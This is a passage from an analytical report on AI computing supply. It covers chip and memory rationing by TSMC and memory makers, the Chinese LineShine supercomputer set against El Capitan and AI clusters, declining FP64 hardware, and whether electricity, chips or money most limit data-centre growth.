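TSMC benefits from sounding confident, and it made these statements while Asian chip shares were falling. Its spending is stronger evidence than its statements, because the company would bear much of the loss if the new factories stood idle.

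### How fast can total capacity grow?

Chip factories normally expand far more slowly than AI computing capacity has been growing. TSMC told investors that its total capacity had historically risen by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that newly added computing capacity was growing 2.5-fold a year, and in November that the capacity to run AI agents was growing 4.6-fold a year. AI capacity could grow so much faster because chips improved, TSMC rapidly expanded a packaging process that had started out small, and AI companies took a growing share of the wafers and memory that other industries had been using.

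Packaging has so far kept up with the number of chips. TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew about 1.9-fold during 2025, and the number of chips has to grow roughly 1.8-fold a year to sustain the recent pace.

The four designers can't keep taking wafers from other industries for long. Suppose their use of advanced logic grows 1.8-fold a year from 12% of the total in 2025. Their share will reach 53% in 2028 if total capacity grows 10% a year, or 36% if it grows 25% a year. Each further doubling of AI chip production would require a large increase in the world's advanced factories, or much better use of each wafer.

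The same shift has gone further in memory, where phone and PC makers have already lost much of their supply. A company that wants more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can still outbid them for factory space, but each time this happens, there is less space left to bid for.

### How suppliers share out scarce chips

Memory prices have risen a long way toward the level at which demand would match supply, but TSMC prices its wafers more cautiously. Wei said in July that a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase would drive customers out of business, and he joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%. TSMC's was about 68%. Because TSMC doesn't raise prices enough to end the shortage, it has to decide who gets the wafers. It works with customers to balance the supply of CPUs, GPUs and other AI chips, which all need the same advanced processes.

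Large buyers try to secure supply years ahead. Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* reports that the big memory makers had committed all their 2026 HBM production to data-centre operators under long-term agreements. Some agreements limit how quickly the price can rise, so a buyer with an old contract may pay less than the market average. Buyers can also help fund new factories with loans or prepayments, as in the reported offers to SK Hynix. This helps the supplier expand and gives the buyer a strong claim on the output.

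Smaller customers have much less bargaining power. Phone makers are using up their stocks of storage chips and buying only the minimum needed to keep their relationships with suppliers. In October 2026, Han reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected leading DRAM makers to cut supply by 30–50% for the next two or three quarters. Total shipments had been rising slightly until then, so the cuts may fall mainly on buyers without long contracts.

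Scarcity also encourages buyers to order more than they need. CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding by both street traders and large manufacturers. PC makers have been buying heavily because they expect less memory to be available in 2027.

### Why suppliers fear building too much

Inflated orders make it hard for suppliers to plan. Suppose three companies each need 100,000 chips but expect to get only two thirds of what they order. Each orders 150,000, and the supplier sees demand for 450,000 chips when the real need is 300,000. If it builds enough capacity to fill every order, a third of that capacity will stand idle.

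Wei described a milder version of this problem in July. He believes each customer gives an honest forecast, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because several ambitious companies may be counting on winning the same business. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand. It has sent teams to check the construction and power supply of data centres in the United States, partly to make sure customers won't leave its chips in storage. In October the company said demand still exceeded supply after accounting for power and customers' finances.

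Memory companies have further reason for caution because their industry has repeatedly gone from shortage to glut. CIGI says they worry about investing too much and causing another collapse, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also warns of overcapacity. A company that starts building a factory now will sell its output in 2028 or later, when many of its competitors' new factories will also be open. Companies spend most of the cost of a factory before it sells anything, so they tend to keep a finished one running even when prices are low, which prolongs the glut.

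Waiting is less risky for TSMC than for most companies, since customers have few alternatives and need years to switch. But the longer the shortage lasts, the more reason customers have to help Samsung, Intel or new entrants. Wei said in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. He expects strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, but isn't sure whether it will dip before then.

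## Do chips limit scientific supercomputers in the same way?

Scientific supercomputers mostly run simulations. Researchers divide the atmosphere, an aircraft wing or a block of metal into a grid of small cells, and the machine uses the laws of physics to work out how each cell changes over a very short time. It then repeats the calculation, sometimes for millions of steps. Laboratories use these simulations to study the climate, batteries and drugs, and nuclear powers use them to check weapons they no longer test.

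Scientific supercomputers need logic, memory and links, just as AI clusters do, but in different proportions. Memory bandwidth often limits them long before arithmetic does, and many of their programs need high-precision arithmetic that AI companies have little use for. These supercomputers also need far fewer chips. LineShine, a Chinese machine that topped the public rankings in 2026, has 45,360 processors with two compute dies each. Even if those dies were the maximum size and only 20 on each wafer worked, the machine would need about 4,500 wafers, roughly 1% of what the four leading US designers of AI chips used in 2025.

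### Why simulations need 64-bit numbers

A 64-bit floating-point number (FP64) holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number (FP32) about 7 and a 16-bit number (FP16) about 3. The extra digits matter when a program adds a small change to a large value. In FP32, 100 million plus 1 is still 100 million, because the format can't hold enough digits to record the change. Simulations with short time steps make such additions constantly, so a quantity that should change slowly may not change at all. Programs also subtract nearly equal numbers, for example to find the difference in pressure between neighbouring cells. The leading digits cancel, and in a short format most of what remains is rounding error.

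AI training tolerates rounding better than scientific computing does. Each update already depends on a random sample of text, so slightly more noise does little harm. Developers also need a model that predicts well rather than an exact value for every parameter.

Some parts of a simulation can also use shorter numbers. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a simulation of turbulence near a wall that ran for 1.5 million steps. The program stored its data in FP32 and kept FP64 for the calculations that most affected the result.

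Higher-precision arithmetic takes up more chip area. An FP64 mantissa has 53 bits and an FP16 mantissa has 11, and a multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of that width, so an FP64 multiplier takes up roughly 23 times the area. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 15 times as many 16-bit operations a second as 64-bit ones.

### HPL and HPCG

The TOP500 list has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It uses a benchmark called High-Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves n equations with n unknowns in FP64. Every unknown appears in every equation, so the machine has to store n² numbers and do about ⅔ × n³ FLOP.

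In the HPL benchmark, LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations, whose data filled 11.3 petabytes (PB). The calculation took about 3.6×10^22 FLOP, or about 3 million for each byte of the original data, which is 4.5 hours of work at the machine's reported speed. HPL mainly measures arithmetic speed because the processors can reuse each number many times. LineShine's HBM holds only 1.45 PB, so most of the data had to sit in ordinary server memory, but the machine still reached 80% of its peak speed.

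A second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), is closer to a simulation on a grid. Each unknown depends only on itself and its nearest neighbours, so an equation has at most 27 terms. For each term, the processor typically reads an 8-byte number and a 4-byte label for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. That is 2 FLOP for 12 bytes, or about 0.17 FLOP per byte. LineShine's memory can deliver about 181 PB/s in total, so the roofline model gives:

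181 PB/s × 0.17 FLOP per byte ≈ 30 petaFLOP/s

The measured score was 22, so memory bandwidth accounts for most of the hundredfold gap between the two benchmarks. The processors also have to read other data, exchange values with neighbouring nodes and repeatedly wait while the whole machine adds up a single total.

The table uses HPCG scores from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

| Machine | HPL (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG (petaFLOP/s) | HPCG as a share of HPL |
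|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, China | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan, US | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier, US | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora, US | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku, Japan | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku dates from 2020 and still ranks third on HPCG. Its processors have about 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth for 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, so they need about 3 FLOP per byte to reach their peak, while LineShine's processors need 15. Doubling the number of arithmetic units on such a chip without improving its memory could nearly double its HPL score but would barely change its HPCG score.

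Real programs often fall between the two benchmarks. In *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how electrons arrange themselves in a silicon crystal, using 20,480 of LineShine's nodes. Two phases that multiply large matrices reached 1.20 and 1.31 exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s), about half the nodes' peak. Another phase updates each grid point from 36 neighbours at an intensity of 0.97 FLOP per byte. It reached only 5.25 trillion FLOP/s per node, 4% of the peak but two thirds of what the memory bandwidth allows. Overall, the main calculation ran at 157.9 petaFLOP/s, or 6% of peak.

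The researchers had already tripled the speed of the grid phase by rearranging the data so that the processors could reuse more of it. They also replaced the standard mathematical software with versions that use less HBM, so more of the simulation fitted in it.

FLOP/s is an imperfect measure of scientific output. A similar simulation in 2023 ran on Frontier at 660 petaFLOP/s but covered only 74,000 atoms. The LineShine simulation covered 100 million atoms at less than a quarter of that speed, because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms rather than to the cube of that number.

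### LineShine's hardware

The National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and its partners began developing LineShine in 2023. The machine entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s and stayed there in November. The last Chinese machine to lead the list was Sunway TaihuLight in 2017.

LineShine has no GPUs. Each of its 22,680 nodes contains two LX2 processors, which are CPUs with a matrix unit in every core. An LX2 has 304 cores, and each core does 128 FLOP per cycle in FP64 at 1.55 GHz:

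304 × 128 × 1.55 billion ≈ 60.3 trillion FLOP/s

According to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026), each of the two dies has 160 cores, but the makers switch off eight of them. As with NVIDIA's A100, this lets them use dies with a few defects.

A GPU's cores work on a matrix in coordinated groups, while each LX2 core can run its own program and fill its own small matrix. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, expects the LX2's design to suit small and irregular problems but to use more energy per operation on large matrices (*ISC'26 recap*, 2026).

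Each processor has 32 GB of HBM, which delivers 4 TB/s, and 256 GB of slower DDR5 memory. The HBM is small for such a fast chip (an H100 has 80 GB), so programmers have to decide what stays in it. Dedicated circuits move data between the two kinds of memory while the cores compute.

The network, called LingQi, gives each node 1.6 terabits a second, or 200 GB/s. Lockwood worked out from a published diagram that the network could consist of fairly simple switches with 32 ports of 100 gigabits each. In this reconstruction, the network's upper layers can carry only about an eighth of the traffic that the nodes can send. That capacity is enough for HPL, and most of the links can be copper, which reduces the cost and the need for imported optical parts.

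LineShine drew 42.2 megawatts during the HPL run. The whole machine delivered 52 billion FLOP/s per watt, compared with 73 billion for the most efficient system on the list.

### What nobody outside the project knows

The Shenzhen centre hasn't said who designed the LX2, which factory made it or on what process. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, attributes the chip to Huawei, and that the project's pilot phase apparently ran on Huawei servers. LineShine also uses some Huawei software, but none of this proves that Huawei designed the processor.

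The usual guess, by elimination, is that SMIC, China's largest chip maker, made the LX2 on its 7 nm-class process, because export rules keep TSMC's advanced factories and EUV machines out of reach. Lockwood notes that foreign companies could still have made some of the dies or joined them together. At peak, the LX2 does only about 9% less FP64 arithmetic per watt than the H100, but much of the H100's silicon serves low-precision arithmetic, so the comparison is weak evidence of where the LX2 was made.

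The memory is also hard to identify. Lockwood suspects from its size and speed that it is HBM2e, an older generation that the Chinese company CXMT may have begun shipping in 2025. Cozma thinks it may be a separate Chinese design rather than standard HBM. The source of the DDR5 is unknown too.

Even the funding is unclear. Dongarra heard in China that the builders had used no government money, but Lockwood doubts this. The funding matters for judging how easily China could build more such machines, because one machine shows that someone could obtain about 45,000 working processors, but not what they cost or how many dies the makers threw away.

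### LineShine and El Capitan

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the TOP500 before LineShine. It uses AMD's MI300A, which combines CPU and GPU dies in one package. The two machines have similar numbers of processors and similar FP64 peaks.

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 45,360 LX2 | about 46,000 MI300A |
| FP64 peak | 2.74 exaFLOP/s | 2.82 exaFLOP/s |
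| HPL | 2.20 exaFLOP/s | 1.81 exaFLOP/s |
| HPL as a share of peak | 80% | 64% |
| HPCG | 22.0 petaFLOP/s | 17.4 petaFLOP/s |
| Mixed precision (HPL-MxP) | 7.9 exaFLOP/s | 16.7 exaFLOP/s |
| Power during HPL | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |

LineShine scores higher than El Capitan on HPL because it reaches a larger share of its peak performance. Lockwood notes that a machine made only of CPUs doesn't have to copy data between CPUs and separate GPUs. That can't be the whole explanation here, since the CPU and GPU in El Capitan's MI300A chips share one memory. El Capitan still delivers about 17% more HPL performance per watt.

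The ranking reverses when programs can use lower-precision numbers. The HPL-MxP benchmark solves the same kind of equations as HPL but does most of the arithmetic in a lower precision. The program finds a rough solution, measures its error in FP64 and calculates a correction, then repeats the last two steps until the answer is as accurate as an FP64 one. El Capitan runs this version 9.2 times as fast as HPL, while LineShine runs it only 3.6 times as fast. LineShine could not have gained much more, because its LX2 chip does only four times as many operations in FP16 as in FP64. The chip's designers gave an unusually large share of it to FP64. LineShine came fourth on this test, behind El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier.

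### How large is LineShine next to an AI cluster?

Each LineShine node can do 482 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and an H100 can do 989 trillion. The comparison is:

22,680 × 482 trillion ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 11,000 H100s

OpenAI had an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about when LineShine came online. By this measure, OpenAI had roughly 150 times the capacity of LineShine, which now leads the world ranking.

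At 40% utilisation, LineShine would take about 17 days to match the compute used in the main training phase of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, and almost seven years to match the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. It may not reach 40%, because it has so little HBM per processor.

The figure of 11,000 depends heavily on which measure we use. It is based on 16-bit arithmetic, where the LX2 is weakest, and the machine looks larger by every other measure in the table.

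| Measure | LineShine's total | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 10.9 exaFLOP/s | 11,000 |
| HBM capacity | 1.45 PB | 18,000 |
| 64-bit arithmetic | 2.7 exaFLOP/s | 41,000 |
| HBM bandwidth | 181 PB/s | 54,000 |

A climate scientist would care most about the last two rows. But even 54,000 H100s would be only about 3% of OpenAI's estimated total.

The comparison is also between a single machine and a company's whole fleet of chips. OpenAI's chips are spread over many sites, and a large share of them answer users' requests, so they don't work as one computer. A fairer comparison is with Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, which Cozma says has more than 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. At 2.5 petaFLOP/s each, together they have about 125 times LineShine's 16-bit peak, though a single job may not use all of them. LineShine is also only one Chinese supercomputer,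 so the comparison doesn't measure China's AI capacity. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that experts took the result more as a display of self-sufficiency than as a sign of where China stands in AI.

### Why did so few new machines appear in 2026?

The November 2026 TOP500 had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history "by a wide margin", according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The previous two lists had 44 and 45. None of the ten fastest machines changed. The combined speed of all 500 systems rose 4.4% in six months to 19.57 exaFLOP/s, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). That is about 9% a year, while the computing capacity that AI companies add each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. HANGANG, a new South Korean machine, supplied 0.34 exaFLOP/s, about two fifths of the net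 increase.

*Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that the organisers pointed to a shift towards AI "factories" and systems that serve many users rather than set speed records. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) likewise attributes the slowdown to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

AI companies buy most of the chips, but that doesn't prove that laboratories went without. The laboratories could have been priced out, or they might not have planned to buy any chips that year.

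Many large machines never appear on the list. Taking part is voluntary, and an HPL run takes engineers time to prepare and then occupies the whole machine for hours. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that owners of private AI clusters regard this as a distraction. The Next Platform (2025) notes that some owners run HPL when they test a new machine but don't submit the result. China also kept its fastest systems off the list for years. Two of them, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through scientific papers.

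The TOP500 is a poor guide to the world's total capacity because it leaves out machines whose owners don't submit results. These omissions explain the drop from 44 new systems to 27 only if owners who would once have submitted results have recently stopped doing so, and there is little evidence of that.

Replacement cycles probably explain much of why the top of the list changed so little. US national laboratories, which use their largest machines for years, had just replaced them in late 2024, when the list gained nearly three times as much new capacity as it did a year later. Cozma had not expected a new leader until Discovery, a planned US system, or the successor to Fugaku came online. Replacement cycles explain less about the lower ranks, where hundreds of universities, companies and weather services buy on different schedules.

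AI demand affects these buyers more directly through prices. LineShine has about 11.6 million GB of DDR5 memory. At the contract prices for a common memory chip, that much would have cost roughly $50 million in October 2025 and $280 million in September 2026. A public laboratory with a fixed budget would have to buy a smaller machine or wait. If many did so, fewer new systems would appear even though factories could have supplied them. This is a plausible explanation for 2026, but neither the organisers' remark nor the count of new systems shows how many purchases AI demand prevented.

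### Chips with less FP64

AI demand also changes which chips scientists can buy. According to NVIDIA's specifications, peak FP64 matrix speed fell from 67 trillion FLOP/s on the H100 to about 40 trillion on Blackwell and just over 1 trillion on Blackwell Ultra. Blackwell Ultra's designers used the space this freed for 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA counted its GPUs in 238 of the 500 systems on the June 2026 list, so its choices affect a large part of scientific computing.

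How much this hurts depends on the program. The grid phase of the silicon simulation does 0.97 FLOP per byte. Both Blackwell models have 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, so it could use at most 7.8 trillion FLOP/s on either. Blackwell can do five times that in FP64, so memory would still be the limit, and the program could run up to twice as fast as on an LX2. In this case scientists benefit from the fast memory that AI companies pay for. On Blackwell Ultra, arithmetic would become the limit, and the program would run at about a sixth of the speed the memory allows.

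Programmers can recover some of the lost FP64 speed by combining many low-precision calculations into a precise result, much as people multiply long numbers by hand. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, we can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, calculate four small products and add them with the right number of zeros. The *Ozaki scheme*, named after the mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki, does this for whole matrices. An 8-bit integer can hold a sign and 7 bits of a number, so a 53-bit mantissa must be split into eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other would take 64 matrix multiplications, but the smallest products barely affect the result, and leaving them out cuts the total to 36.

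The H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second. Dividing by 36 gives the equivalent of 55 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than its FP64 units provide. On Blackwell, the same calculation gives about 140 trillion, more than three times the speed of its FP64 units. The scheme would slow LineShine down, because an LX2 would get only 27 trillion instead of 60 trillion. Newer versions of the scheme need fewer multiplications, which improves all these figures.

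Splitting the numbers and adding up the products takes time and memory, so real gains are smaller. Accuracy can also suffer when a matrix contains both very large and very small values, unless the program uses more slices. The main limitation is that the scheme speeds up only matrix multiplication, so it would help with HPL and the dense phases of the silicon simulation but not with HPCG, which is limited by memory access. LineShine's programmers have rewritten some grid calculations as matrix multiplications, and similar rewriting could widen the use of emulation.

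Scientists can also replace part of a simulation with a trained model. Dongarra describes a global climate simulation on LineShine, with cells 1 km wide, in which AI models replace some of the physics calculations and cut the computation needed by 62%. Researchers then have to check that the model stays accurate in conditions it wasn't trained on.

Buyers who still need FP64 hardware have few suppliers left. Lockwood argues that the FP64 market is too small for Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to design a line of chips for it, with AMD a partial exception. There is no sign that the LX2 will go on sale. If a processor cost $500 million to design, the design cost would be about $11,000 per chip when spread over LineShine's 45,360 chips, compared with $500 per chip for a company that sold a million.

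## Is electricity or money the tighter limit?

A data centre needs electricity and a great deal of money as well as chips. Some people in the industry believe electricity is now scarcer than chips, and others expect investors to lose patience before either runs out. Chen (2026), in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*, reports that TSMC's C.C. Wei saw bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers all at once. Power and chips can both be bottlenecks because one company may lack power while another lacks chips.

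### How to tell which input binds

Each kind of shortage should leave different traces in the market:

| Sign | If electricity binds | If chips bind | If money binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | buyers hold chips they can't plug in | buyers install chips as they arrive | suppliers hold unsold chips |
| Halls with power | full | partly empty, awaiting deliveries | partly empty, though chips are on sale |
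| Rent for older chips | falls compared with newer ones | holds up or rises | falls |
| Delivery times | longest for grid connections and power equipment | longest for chips and their components | short |
| What buyers pay extra for | sites that already have power | early delivery of chips or memory | loans and later payment |

Rents for older chips help show whether power or new chips are harder to get, because older chips use power less efficiently. In 8-bit arithmetic, NVIDIA's Rubin does about 2.7 times as much work per watt as the H100. An owner who was short of power but could easily buy Rubins would replace the H100s with them. If H100s stay in use and their rent rises, new chips are probably hard to get.

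All these signs can mislead. A long delivery time shows that supply adjusts slowly, but supply may not be short today. Empty halls are also ambiguous, since a half-empty one may simply be new. The International Energy Agency (IEA) paper *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes operators filling data centres gradually and often asking for a larger grid connection than they need at first.

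### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power. Slow construction may therefore have been part of the problem, as well as slow grid connections.

It is harder to tell how common this was. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take six months to go into service, only 12 million of these were running. If they take three months, about 16 million were. Sales were growing so fast that even an ordinary three-month installation delay would have left a fifth of all the capacity ever sold waiting. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation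 took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks. A worsening power shortage would have made installation slower, but CoreWeave is only one company.

Companies rarely publish how much data center space they have with power but no chips. The closest evidence is TSMC's statement in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply even after accounting for how much power its customers had. If that is right, those customers could have run more chips than TSMC could make.

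Rental prices show a shortage of computing. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% since the start of the year. A renter pays for the chip, the building and the electricity together, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them was scarce. But it is evidence against money being the limit, since customers were willing and able to pay more.

A deal between two AI developers gives more evidence about the value of older chips. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 opened with more than 100,000 H100s and has a capacity of about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the rent were for Colossus 1 alone, it would come to about $50,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, almost twice the 2025 purchase price of an H100. The real figure is lower because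 the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, as well as buildings and power. Even at half that rate, a year's rent would roughly equal the price of the chip.

On delivery times, Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer has to wait as its plans grow:

| What the developer needs | Size of its computing investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
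| A new data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

By these estimates, power stations take less time to build than new chip factories but slightly more than upgrades to existing factories. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and transmission lines alongside memory and advanced packaging on a chart that runs up to six years. Delivery times therefore don't clearly show whether power or chips are the tighter limit.

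Buyers have also paid extra for both chips and power. Some have planned their own power stations so they can open data centers sooner, and others have offered to finance memory makers' production lines. Together, these signs suggest that chips were the more general limit in 2026, while power limited particular companies and places.

### The case for electricity

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* makes the strongest claim for power, saying that "Power supply, not silicon, now sets the upper bound" on how fast companies can deploy new computing capacity. It lists slow grid connections, shortages of transformers and switchgear, cooling, permits and local politics. But its evidence that power is scarcer than chips is thin, because neither of the two examples it cites shows that chips were standing idle. One is a 2024 warning from ASML that energy use "could set a ceiling on training capability"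 in the future. The other is the 38.7 megawatts that the Aurora supercomputer draws, which shows only that large machines need a lot of power.

The better evidence comes from the grids. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, double the present level. The agency also warned of strain on grids and on the supply of equipment. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that 93 large AI sites alone would have a capacity of about 50 gigawatts (GW), roughly the peak demand of Great Britain. According to the Outlook, the data centres planned in some of the main growth markets would, if all were built, need more power than the area's entire current peak demand.

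Electricity is difficult to get quickly. Before a large new user can connect, the grid operator has to check whether its lines, transformers and power stations can handle the extra load. If they can't, the user waits for upgrades, which may include new transmission lines across many people's land. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are stalled in connection queues worldwide. That total is weak evidence about data centres because it also includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries waiting to supply power.

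Equipment is short as well. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. AI sites need more specialised electrical equipment than older data centres, because the power used by AI servers of a given size rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025. The IEA expects another fourfold increase by 2027, when a single rack could have the same peak demand as 65 households.

The IEA saw bottlenecks in chip manufacturing as well as in energy, so it kept its projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025, even though investment had boomed.

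### On-site power and flexible demand

Developers who can't wait for the grid can generate their own electricity. *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), by Bloomberg's energy research arm, BloombergNEF, says so many gas-fired plants are planned at data centres because of grid delays and the "huge financial rewards" of opening early.

Few of these plants exist yet. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects. The IEA calculates that an owner has to install 30–70% more generation than the data centre needs. A grid has many power stations, so others can take over when one fails, but a separate site has to keep its own spares. AI servers can also change their power use by more than half of a site's rated capacity within a second, which generators struggle to follow without batteries.

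The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would cover roughly a third to a half of the 50 GW planned at the 93 large AI sites. But developers need the same scarce turbines as everyone else, so the agency isn't sure that generating power on site will be faster than waiting for the grid.

Flexible demand could help sooner. Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so grids have spare capacity the rest of the time. Suppose a region can supply 10 GW, and its demand exceeds 9 GW for only 50 hours a year. A 1 GW data centre could connect without any new power stations if it agreed to switch to batteries or its own generators, or to shut down, for those 50 hours. Even if it shut down completely, it would lose less than 0.6% of its yearly output.

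Grid operators call such an arrangement a *non-firm connection*. The IEA estimates that more flexible connections and technology that increases the usable capacity of existing lines could make room for up to 1,600 GW of the queued projects in the near term. Regulators and grid companies would have to change their rules, and the results of recent reforms are uncertain. BloombergNEF finds no evidence so far that Texas's new process of studying queued projects in batches has helped.

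### What a gigawatt costs

Electricity makes up a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, so developers have a strong reason to pay whatever it takes to get it. Suppose a 1 GW site has 400,000 chips, the number implied by NVIDIA's plan for Rubin. In round numbers, suppose each chip costs $75,000 with its share of servers and networks, the building, cooling and electrical equipment cost $12 million per megawatt, and electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The chips are assumed to last 5 years and the building 15.

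| | Cost to build | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networks | $30 billion | $6.0 billion | 80% |
| Building, cooling and electrical equipment | $12 billion | $0.8 billion | 11% |
| Electricity | none | $0.7 billion | 9% |
| Total | $42 billion | $7.5 billion | 100% |

The total leaves out staff and interest, and including them would make electricity's share even smaller. If the price of electricity doubled, the yearly cost would rise by only 9%.

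Delay costs much more than electricity. Once bought, the chips lose about $500 million in value each month, whether or not they are running, which is more than the cost of eight months of electricity.

A gas plant might cost $2.5 billion per gigawatt. A one-gigawatt site that needs 30–70% extra capacity would therefore spend $3.3–4.3 billion on the plant, about a tenth of the cost of the rest of the site. If gas power costs about the same to run as grid power, the plant pays for itself if it lets the site open six and a half to eight and a half months earlier. This assumes the chips would otherwise sit in storage, so a developer who can delay the chip order until the power is ready has less to gain.

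Epoch AI's research overview, *AI energy use*, includes a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The cost split supports this view over several years, because buyers willing to pay double for electricity give turbine makers and grid companies good reason to expand. The support is much weaker over one year, because paying double doesn't help a data centre that opens this winter if nobody can deliver a transformer before next winter.

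### The case for money

AI spending is now large relative to the world economy. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. They now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. Epoch AI estimates that all spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world economic output.

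The largest cloud companies used to pay for their data centres from profits, but the spending now takes up most of their operating profit. To keep increasing it, they have to borrow or sell shares. The pace of construction then depends on interest rates, the economy, and how much lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

Those expectations have to be high. Suppose companies spend $1 trillion a year on equipment that lasts five years on average. Once they have done so for five years, they need $1 trillion a year in income, after running costs, to break even. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because some of the new chips earn money by choosing advertisements or serving ordinary cloud customers, but it shows how much the industry's income has to grow.

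Anthropic's accounts show the risk to a single company. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's November 2026 securities filing showed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, after a profit in the previous quarter. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. It also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

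A developer with too little capacity has to rent more at short notice, at a high price. It can get a better price by signing for many years, but then it has to pay even if its customers leave or its rivals get cheaper. Anthropic's expensive short contracts are therefore evidence that computing capacity was scarce, while its long commitments show how much now depends on future income.

Investors who are unsure of the return will also prefer to build ten times as much, see what it earns and then decide on the next tenfold step, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. Epoch AI mentions an economic model that found it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but considers that result dubious. When OpenAI's Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

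Money was not the binding input for the industry as a whole in 2026. If it had been, memory makers would have had unsold stock and GPU rents would have fallen. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) cites a Bank of America forecast that data center spending will rise from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028. Money matters more for later years, because suppliers are deciding now how many factories and turbines to build, based on what they expect customers to be able to pay.

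### How the largest developers can outgrow the world

A single developer can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI has estimated how much more the leading developers could take.

Its figure of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI is based on the 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three had less than 4 million, or 20–30% of the capacity in operation. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world total, but their leading AI laboratories may have used only half of that. All five developers together therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. These are rough estimates, and those for Google and Meta are close to guesses.

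The rest went to cloud customers, smaller model developers, companies running open models, and systems for image generation, protein research and social media recommendations. A developer with enough money can outbid many of these users. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 300,000 H100-equivalents without any factory making an extra chip.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this can go on with two companies that start with 20% of the world's capacity. If their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year:

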